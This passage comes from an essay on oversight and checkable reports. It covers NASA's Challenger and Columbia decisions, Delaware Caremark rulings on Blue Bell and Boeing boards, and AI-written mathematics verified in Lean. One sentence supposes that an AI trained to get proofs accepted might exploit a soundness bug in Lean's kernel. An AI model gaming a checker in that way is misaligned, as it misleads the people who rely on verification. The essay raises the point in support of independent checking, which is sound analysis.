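| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary ring | Marshall imposed a launch constraint and then waived it |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and soot in two field joints | Nobody raised it at the next headquarters review |

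The designers had expected no erosion. Erosion in the field joints never got deeper than in the first case, but people came to accept new kinds of damage, first an eroded primary O-ring, then soot behind it, and then heat on the backup ring.

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from an O-ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, and reviewers took this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. A later model predicted a loss of no more than 0.070 inches for the nozzle joints, but the primary ring from 51-B had lost 0.171 inches. Headquarters learned of that damage in July 1985 but not that it was more than twice the prediction.

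Marshall blamed the leak test, in which workers pumped air between the two rings and checked whether the pressure held. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty alone could hold the air in, so a joint could pass even if its primary ring did not seal. Marshall therefore decided to test nozzle joints at 200 pounds, as it already did with field joints. Air at that pressure blew holes in the putty, so a joint could pass only if the ring sealed, but the holes also gave hot gas a path to the ring. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds, and 88% at 200 pounds. The higher pressure made the test more reliable but probably made the joint less safe in flight.

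A launch constraint marks a problem serious enough to stop a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed one after flight 51-B. He also had the authority to waive it, and did so for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint required the project to show, before each flight, that the latest damage was still within its experience.

Challenger then flew with no constraint or waiver on record. In December 1985 Thiokol had asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed them. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but the staff who ran the system marked the problem closed five days before the launch.

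### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier launch, 51-C, the joints had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In bench tests, a ring had stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

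In a teleconference on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed its reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people then left the line for half an hour. During the break, Jerald Mason, a senior vice president at Thiokol, told Robert Lund, its head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch.

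Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly. The evening before the Challenger launch, its engineers instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Missing evidence therefore counted in favor of launching, whereas an auditor would have treated it as a reason to decline to give an opinion.

The data looked inconclusive partly because the managers compared only flights with damage. Soot had passed the rings at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission added the undamaged flights:

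| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage in a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.3%

This somewhat overstates the case, since the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data. But the undamaged flights were on file and could have been included without any new tests. As with Senegal's debt figures, the data used were incomplete, though here the missing items were the reassuring ones.

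### How deviance becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger case because she wanted to study an organization that had broken its own rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the accident's fortieth anniversary, she recalls that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". In the original documents, she instead found people who consistently followed NASA's procedures. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, she used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

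The erosion found after 41-B shows how the process works:

1. An anomaly appears. Thiokol filed a report on the eroded rings.
2. An analysis finds it tolerable. Thiokol put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, just under the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in the laboratory.
3. A safe flight seems to confirm the analysis. Headquarters approved the next mission, 41-C, and the crew came home, although a nozzle ring had eroded again.
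4. The tolerated damage becomes the new baseline. Ten months later, after the much worse damage on 51-C, the chart for headquarters called the risk acceptable and referred back to the review for 41-C.

Each review thus started from the last decision instead of the original design. Suppose reviewers accept any erosion up to 20% deeper than the worst they have already accepted. If they begin at 0.010 inches, ten rounds can take them to

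0.010 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.062 inches

That is six times the starting point, although no single decision allowed an increase of more than a fifth. People who supervise AI agents could gradually accept larger irregularities in the same way if they judge each new one only against those that did not cause earlier runs to fail.

Safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If each flight has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This is 98% if *p* is one in a thousand and 79% if *p* is one in a hundred, so the shuttle's record before the Challenger accident was weak evidence for one probability over the other. Even if *p* were 12%, the chance of such a run would have been about 5%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared relying on past safe flights to playing Russian roulette and concluding, after surviving one round, that the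 next is less risky.

### The silent safety program

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited the safety staff to the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the staff who checked the hardware reported to the director in charge of developing it, and their numbers fell while the flight rate rose. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and apparently thought that routine flights needed less checking.

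NASA also reduced the reporting it required. Until 1983, Marshall had to tell the program manager's office in Houston about all problems and trends affecting flight-critical hardware. After that, it had to report only problems with parts that several projects shared or with the connections between the projects' hardware. The safety director in Houston had proposed the change to streamline the system. Throughout 1984 and 1985, Marshall did not send its monthly problem reports to the program manager. The only copy sent to Houston went to a flight control engineer.

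Nobody analyzed the trend in field joint damage either. The joints had shown damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of quality assurance, said afterwards that Marshall had the data and that, arranged the right way, it "just jumps off the page". The safety staff could have done the analysis with those records.

The reports that did go up the chain got shorter on the way. Thiokol's analysis of the 51-C damage filled 18 pages at one of Marshall's reviews and warned that cold made leaks more likely. Headquarters saw one page, which did not mention temperature. Managers reported problems outside past experience, but each case they tolerated widened that experience, so they had less to report as the damage got worse. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Houston, so the erosion never entered the log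 that Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, reviewed.

After the teleconference, Mulloy called Aldrich to tell him that the booster recovery ships were in rough seas. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, because he considered it a booster matter that his level had already resolved. Aldrich later testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. The commission concluded that Moore had been unintentionally misled over the preceding months, but it criticized Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Houston, and it had not done so.

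### Foam strikes before Columbia

Chunks of insulating foam regularly came off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris, and they required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), orbiters came back with an average of 143 pits in their heat-resistant tiles, and foam probably caused most of them.

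Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam near the struts that held the orbiter to the tank. After the first known loss, in 1983, NASA formally listed it as an in-flight anomaly, which staff had to resolve before the next launch. They closed the anomaly by repairing the tiles but did not correct the cause of the foam loss. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted risk" and another called foam loss "not a safety-of-flight issue". The board found that managers came to confuse the two labels, even though only the first means that a danger exists.

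In October 2002, a chunk of foam from the same ramp struck a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended listing another in-flight anomaly, but managers instead asked the tank project to find the cause. The deadline was set for after the next launch, then moved to after Columbia's flight. Because the foam loss was not officially an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and nobody did.

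The case for flying on was that foam had not endangered an orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. Those three were the relevant sample, and it was tiny. If 63% of such losses were deadly, three harmless ones in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on a given flight. The office left out earlier losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never shed foam. The board later found that the left ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 missions with usable pictures, or about 10%, including Columbia's final flight. Two of the seven losses had gone unnoticed until the board asked NASA to look through its old images. At 10% a flight, the chance of a loss on at least one of the next two flights was 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's estimate.

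### The pictures NASA did not take

Foam from the ramp hit Columbia's left wing on 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts' group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to look into having the Defense Department photograph the wing in orbit. According to NASA (2011), the department's equipment was far better than NASA's own, and a procedure for requesting it had long existed. Page's request was the first of three for images, and the accident board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now. Program managers declined to ask for the pictures.

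NASA had acted differently in 1988, when debris hit the shuttle Atlantis. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, which Columbia did not carry on its last flight. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile, and its commander thought that only a thick aluminum plate under the gap had prevented a burn-through. By 2003, managers regarded foam damage as a maintenance job between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that managers assumed nothing could have been done for the crew, although the board described a repair or rescue that might have worked.

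NASA could have checked its reassuring analysis against pictures of Columbia's wing with little effort, although the pictures might not have settled how badly the wing was damaged. Managers thought the check was unnecessary because they already believed that foam was harmless, which was the belief the check would have tested.

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for schedule?

A rival explanation is that managers understood the danger and took the risk to stay on schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which a firm breaks rules when it expects to gain more than it loses.

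Managers faced schedule pressure before both accidents. Mulloy objected that a 53°F limit might delay Challenger's launch until April, and the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Before Columbia's flight, NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that the pressure was undue, but the accident board agreed with the workers who said it was.

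The evidence that managers knew how dangerous the flights were is much weaker. Officials have a motive to say after an accident that they thought the flight was safe, but the commission found the same belief in letters that Marshall's managers wrote before the accident. Mulloy also put the launch constraint in writing, which would be odd for someone who wanted to conceal a known danger. According to PSNet's summary, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), Vaughan's book gives more weight to other causes, namely that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organization and that people explained away unwelcome test results.

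The two explanations are compatible. A manager with a deadline has a reason to accept a weak argument that erosion or foam is harmless, and may then sincerely believe it. The difference still matters to a principal, because managers who are hiding a known risk might admit it under questioning or be exposed by a colleague, while managers who believe the reassuring story will repeat it in good faith. Headquarters would therefore have learned more by examining the O-rings and the flight data than by questioning the managers again.

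### Is the pattern visible only in hindsight?

A stronger objection is that any large program tolerates many anomalies, and investigators look closely only at the ones that killed people. If a program tolerates 100 anomalies and two of them are deadly, a manager who grounds the fleet over each one will be wrong 98 times. Both shuttle cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so we cannot use them to estimate how often accepting anomalies as normal leads to disaster. The literature on Challenger is also less independent than its size suggests. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, observes that later writers mostly relied on the commission's evidence and added analysis that confirmed its view.

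Vaughan described the pattern seven years before Columbia was lost, which is better evidence for her theory than if she had fitted it to the accident afterward. But this is only one success, and because Vaughan contributed to the Columbia investigation, the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

The objection is much weaker against the narrower claim that NASA had lost its assurance of safety. In June 1985 anyone with the data could see that a nozzle O-ring had eroded by more than twice the predicted maximum. The following month the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the same failure in a field joint could lead to loss of life. In October 2002 managers could have checked the false claim, used to justify continued flights, that the design of the bipod ramp had not changed. Recognizing these problems did not require knowledge of the accidents, and the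 certificates would have been just as poorly supported if both crews had landed safely.

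## What the law asked of directors at Blue Bell and Boeing

A company's directors depend on reports at least as much as NASA's managers did. A board typically meets only a few times a year, and most of what it hears comes from the managers it oversees. If something goes badly wrong, shareholders can ask a court to decide whether the directors tried hard enough to stay informed.

American companies choose the state in which they incorporate, and that state's law governs what directors owe the company, wherever it does business. About two-thirds of the 500 largest have chosen Delaware. Specialist judges in its Court of Chancery decide disputes over directors' duties without juries, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals. Other states have been trying to lure companies away by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference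 to Directors* (2026).

### A duty to try

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" against their employees. The modern duty comes from a later case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to bring them "timely, accurate information".

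Allen thought Caremark's directors had very probably met this duty. They had an ethics committee, legal advice, and a report from the audit firm Price Waterhouse that found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. He approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). It held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to oversee it, for example by ignoring its warnings. In either case, they must have known that they were neglecting their duty.

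The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees had not reported suspicious transactions. The lower court had acknowledged that "information was not reaching the board" because the bank's controls were ineffective. But the shareholders lost because the directors had tried to oversee compliance. AmSouth had a compliance department of 19 people, an officer who briefed the board every year, and a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter.

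Few of these claims succeed, mainly because the shareholders must show bad faith. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and the courts treat knowingly neglecting oversight as disloyalty. Because the shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they must also show, with specific facts, that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. They have to do this before they can question witnesses, using whatever records they have managed to get.

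### What reached Blue Bell's board

Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in April 2015 because of listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections. Three people had died. A shareholder obtained board records and sued. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, recounts the allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage:

| Period | What managers knew | What the board heard, according to its minutes |
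|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2013 | Inspectors had repeatedly found poor hygiene, including condensation dripping into food, and five listeria tests in 2013 were positive | Nothing about listeria |
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing, at a meeting five days after the second report |
| April 2014 | More tests for listeria were positive, and other bacteria were far above legal limits | A "good report" from the Texas environmental agency |
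| September 2014 | Positive listeria tests had continued, and reached ten for the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 13 to 21 February 2015 | Texas health officials and the company both found listeria | Nothing, at a meeting on 19 February |
| 23 to 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall | The recall, in the first recorded discussion of the problem |

Both pieces of good news may have been accurate. A director who checked them would then have found nothing wrong, just as an auditor could have confirmed every loan in an incomplete ledger. To discover the problem, the board needed all the inspection and laboratory results, not only the ones managers chose to mention.

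The directors replied that the law already required Blue Bell to meet food safety rules, that government inspectors visited regularly, and that the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits. The lower court accepted this as a monitoring system and dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court reversed because those rules and inspections gave managers information about food safety but did not ensure that it reached the board. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made little besides ice cream.

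The ruling required only that directors try to create a reporting system, not that the reports be good. Strine wrote that the court was "not examining the effectiveness" of a board's system after the fact.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes it repeatedly forced the nose down when it should not have.

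Boeing's board had five committees, none of them responsible for aircraft safety. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), drawing on the shareholders' complaint and the company's documents, recounts that three people who attended the 2011 meeting where the board approved the MAX said no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. Engineers could raise concerns with an internal safety review board, but it did not report to the directors.

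A week after the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors in a half-page email that the MAX fleet was safe. He did not mention MCAS. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had estimated in a quick analysis that without a fix the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. When The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false".

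Boeing's directors first discussed the crash 25 days after it happened, on an optional call for which no minutes exist. At their December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, 13 days before the second plane crashed, they decided to postpone any investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds because they appeared to have had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and to have ignored the first crash. She described management's reports to the board as "one-sided at best and false at worst". She cited emails from one director, Arthur Collins, as evidence that the directors knew what was missing. After the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and safety. He also recalled that every board meeting had opened with product safety at another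 company where he and Boeing's lead director had both served.

The parties settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports, so no trial tested the allegations. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, which was about 1% of the $20 billion that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it by 2020, excluding litigation.

### A regulator that relied on Boeing's engineers

Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen the safety of the MAX by following its certification, in which the FAA decides whether a design meets its safety rules. But the FAA relied heavily on Boeing. American law lets the agency authorize a manufacturer's employees to do much of this work on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The FAA can keep the most important items for its own staff, but it needs to know which items those are.

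In 2014 Boeing sent the FAA an assessment of what could go wrong with the MCAS software. The assessment did not cover repeated activation, and Boeing classified MCAS as not critical to safety. Boeing changed the design in 2016 so that MCAS could also activate at low speeds, but did not update the assessment. In an internal analysis, Boeing found that a failure could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, and then assumed that they would respond within four.

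Official reviews confirmed that the FAA had not checked MCAS well. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA gave it little attention. A House committee found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA failed to pass on important information, and that their two roles conflicted.

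Delegation made some sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could. The problem was that Boeing also influenced what the FAA chose to examine. An FAA engineer who had the current design and a reason to study it might have found the flaw in MCAS fairly quickly.

The directors were then relying on a regulator that relied on their own company. Muilenburg cited the tests required for FAA certification when he assured them that the plane was safe. Foreign airlines and regulators depended on the FAA too. Lion Air had asked for pilot simulator training, but Boeing insisted that a computer course was enough, which was also the FAA's position. Many organizations therefore appeared to have accepted the MAX as safe, but much of their confidence came from the same few analyses at Boeing.

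### Officers, records and new claims

The 2021 ruling dismissed the shareholders' claims against Boeing's officers, the senior managers who run the company, without deciding whether officers also have a Caremark duty. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that they do, in a case where shareholders accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. Officers must try to gather the information needed for their own areas and report serious warnings upward. The duty to report is relevant to both Blue Bell and Boeing, where senior managers had received the bad news but had not passed it to the board. The McDonald's claims later failed, partly because the board had responded to the problem.

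In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can normally demand, making it harder for them to get evidence. They can now get mainly formal documents, such as minutes and materials given to the board in connection with its decisions. A court can order more only if the shareholder shows a compelling need. In the first Boeing case, shareholders received more than 44,000 documents, and the emails from Collins helped them show what the directors knew. Shareholders would probably struggle to get such emails now. They also can't easily use evidence from other lawsuits instead. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that Zurn barred shareholders in a second Boeing case from using evidence gathered through pretrial discovery to write their complaint.

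These limits make the content of minutes more important. The courts inferred that the Blue Bell and Boeing boards had not discussed safety because their records showed no such discussion. A board can protect itself from that inference by putting safety on every agenda, whether or not the discussion is useful.

Courts still allow some Caremark claims to proceed. A case against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, though the parties soon settled. That September the Court of Chancery allowed oversight claims over the drug maker Teligent to proceed (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*). In another 2025 ruling on Regions Bank, the court accepted that several weak warnings could together amount to a serious one.

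### Missing bolts and missing records

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Factory workers had removed four bolts from the panel to reach defective rivets and had not put them back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the panel after they closed it. Anyone who looked in the right place could have seen that the bolts were missing, but nothing in the paperwork showed that the panel needed checking.

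Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge. By then Boeing's board had a safety committee that included experts in engineering and aviation, and it discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the reports the board had received over three years, which they argued were full of warnings.

Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that Zurn thought the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If courts used every reported problem against directors, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer reports.

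One of those reported problems concerned the records themselves. Boeing's mechanics must stamp each manufacturing step as complete and keep records of parts they remove and replace. Yim, Cohen and Weiden note in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that reports to the board in 2022 and 2023 disclosed that the company had broken these rules for years. The court found that the reports did not show that the board needed to act, and that management was in any case working on the problem, although without meaningful improvement. This somewhat resembles NASA's gradual acceptance of foam strikes, since a known fault appeared in one report after another.

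### Must the reports be checkable?

The cases give a fairly consistent answer:

| Case | Reporting to the board on the relevant risk | How well it worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark, 1996 | Ethics committee, outside audit and legal advice | The board was partly unaware of what employees were doing | The judge called the claims "extremely weak" |
| AmSouth, 2006 | Annual briefings and quarterly committee reviews | Information did not reach the board | Dismissed |
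| Blue Bell, 2019 | None required | The board heard only good news until the recall | Allowed to proceed |
| Boeing, 2021 | None required | Managers assured the board that the plane was safe | Allowed to proceed |
| Boeing, 2026 | Two committees and regular reports | The board learned of faulty records, but the fault persisted | Dismissed |

The outcomes depended on whether the board had tried to set up a system, not on whether the system worked. Allen said the information should be accurate, but he asked only that the system be adequate "in concept and design". He also thought directors could assume their employees were honest unless they had grounds to suspect deception. Directors who receive regular reports that nobody can check have therefore probably met the duty if they believe the system is reasonable.

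The 2021 Boeing ruling comes closest to requiring directors to check what management tells them. Zurn criticized the board for declining to test the little information it had received after the first crash, even when press reports contradicted that information. Directors therefore cannot accept management's word once they have a clear warning that it may be wrong. But Boeing's directors were warned by a plane crash and then by newspaper articles, and reports usually become uncheckable with much less publicity.

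Directors who fail to notice that their reports have become uncheckable are unlikely to be liable either, because liability requires them to know that they are neglecting their duty. Even if they do notice, the problem may not count as a red flag, the courts' term for a warning that directors must not ignore. The 2026 ruling requires a red flag to point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. A report that a factory's records are unreliable doesn't point to any particular harm, because bad records can hide almost anything. An auditor would regard such a wide-ranging problem as pervasive and might disclaim an opinion, but under the Caremark test the same breadth makes the warning easier to dismiss as a general business risk.

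The rule also gives directors a reason not to check the reports they receive. Suppose two boards receive the same monthly safety report. One hires an engineer to test it and gets a letter saying that the figures cannot be verified, while the other never asks. If neither board then does anything and an accident follows, shareholders can use the letter against the first board but have no such document to use against the second. A board that asks and then acts on the answer is legally safer than either, so the incentive mainly affects directors who suspect they would not like what they found.

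### Should the standard be stricter?

The main argument for leniency is that a stricter test would drive good people off boards. Allen thought shareholders probably benefit when directors' liability is hard to prove, because qualified people are then more willing to serve. If Boeing's 12 directors had split the $237.5 million settlement equally and paid it personally, each would have owed about $20 million, far more than a director can expect to earn from the job. Allen also argued that investors who spread their money over many companies want each one to take sensible risks, which a director facing personal ruin would avoid. Another argument for leniency is that judges see a decision only after it has gone wrong.

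Critics answer that investors with shares in many companies do not benefit if one company's failure damages the others. The legal scholars John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon made this argument about large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. It seems weaker for Blue Bell, whose recall probably did little harm to other companies. Neither this argument nor the one it answers includes the harm to people who ate the ice cream or boarded the planes.

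Insurance weakens both sides' arguments. Boeing's directors did not have to pay $20 million each, so the settlement threatens board recruitment less than its size suggests. For the same reason, stricter liability might not change directors' behavior much.

The defenders are probably right that judges should not decide, after an accident, which of a hundred reported risks a board ought to have acted on. But a court could ask whether the directors had ever found out who checked the reports on the company's most important risks, and what those people had been unable to check. Like the existing test, this concerns the directors' effort, not the quality of their decisions. Even a board with no engineers could ask these questions, although it would still need outside help where a check is too technical for it, as may be true of a long mathematical proof.

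The question may become more pressing as companies hand work to AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over AI oversight as of 14 May 2026. The law firm Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns directors that AI makes errors that take users expertise and considerable time to spot. AI agents could give a board detailed safety reports for every meeting at almost no cost. Under the present test, those reports would help show that the directors had tried to stay informed, even if nobody had checked the reports.

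## Mathematical papers written by AI and checked by computer

A verifier who knows less than the reporter often has little choice but to take the reporter's word. The aviation regulator largely took Boeing's word because Boeing's engineers understood their aircraft better than it did. In mathematics, however, a fairly simple computer program can now check AI-written proofs that even experts find hard to read.

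### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

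The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

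About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog run by Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any Lean code, but that is only weak evidence that the code prevents errors, and how Lean works is a better reason for confidence. A single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code anyway.

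### How a proof checker works

Some answers are much harder to find than to check. Factoring 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence that accompanies a claim and makes it much easier to check than it was to produce.

A proof written in Lean is a certificate for a theorem. Suppose an author claims that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to some whole number added to itself. The proof could go as follows:

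1. Call the numbers *a* and *b*. Since both are even, *a* = *j* + *j* and *b* = *k* + *k* for some *j* and *k*.
2. So *a* + *b* = (*j* + *j*) + (*k* + *k*), which equals (*j* + *k*) + (*j* + *k*) by the rules of addition.
3. This is *j* + *k* added to itself, so *a* + *b* is even.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps, basic rules or theorems that the kernel has already checked. If the author had written (*j* − *k*) + (*j* − *k*) in the second step, the kernel would have rejected the proof, but a tired human reader could miss the same sign error on page 90 of a manuscript.

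The author's honesty and ability therefore don't matter, but the kernel has to be correct. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) stresses that the kernel is small and that people can export proofs and check them independently. Independent checking is worth doing because Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof pass, and an AI trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to exploit one.

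### Refereeing without proof code

OpenAI warns in its own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". About 400 manuscripts had no Lean code, so checking them means finding people to read them. A referee has to follow the argument, fill in skipped steps and decide which steps to examine closely, and everyone else then has to trust the referee.

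Checking a proof can take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof was formally verified only in November 2026. Mathematicians can also be unsure of their own proofs. Slides by the developers of Lean (2026) say that Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with one of his proofs, still had small doubts about it, and in 2020 challenged others to formalize it, meaning to rewrite it in code that a computer can check.

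If an expert needed two weeks to read each of the 400 manuscripts, one person would take about 15 years to read them all. The same mismatch between reporting and checking left English councils' auditors with a backlog, but here the reporter needed only hours of computing for each result.

A certificate moves much of the work from the verifier to the reporter. Demanding one used to be unreasonable, because formalizing a proof was slow and needed special expertise. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. A journal could probably now require proof code for many papers without excluding authors who have never learned Lean.

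### A proof of 15,000 pages

Proof checkers can also verify arguments that no single person has fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that Lean had checked in full. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), company staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result is about 43.1 million lines of code. The team found many small errors in the published articles and had to resolve 34 departures from them that were more notable.

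Checking a proof at this scale takes a powerful computer. By September, Anthropic's agents had produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard tried to run the check, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, which is when Lean does its checking. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

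Buzzard had been practically unable to verify the proof, but only because he lacked a big enough computer. He ended up checking the reporter's work on the reporter's machine. A more suspicious verifier could rent a machine elsewhere and repeat the test, which is far easier than finding a second expert to referee thousands of pages.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one the paper claims. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the whole numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

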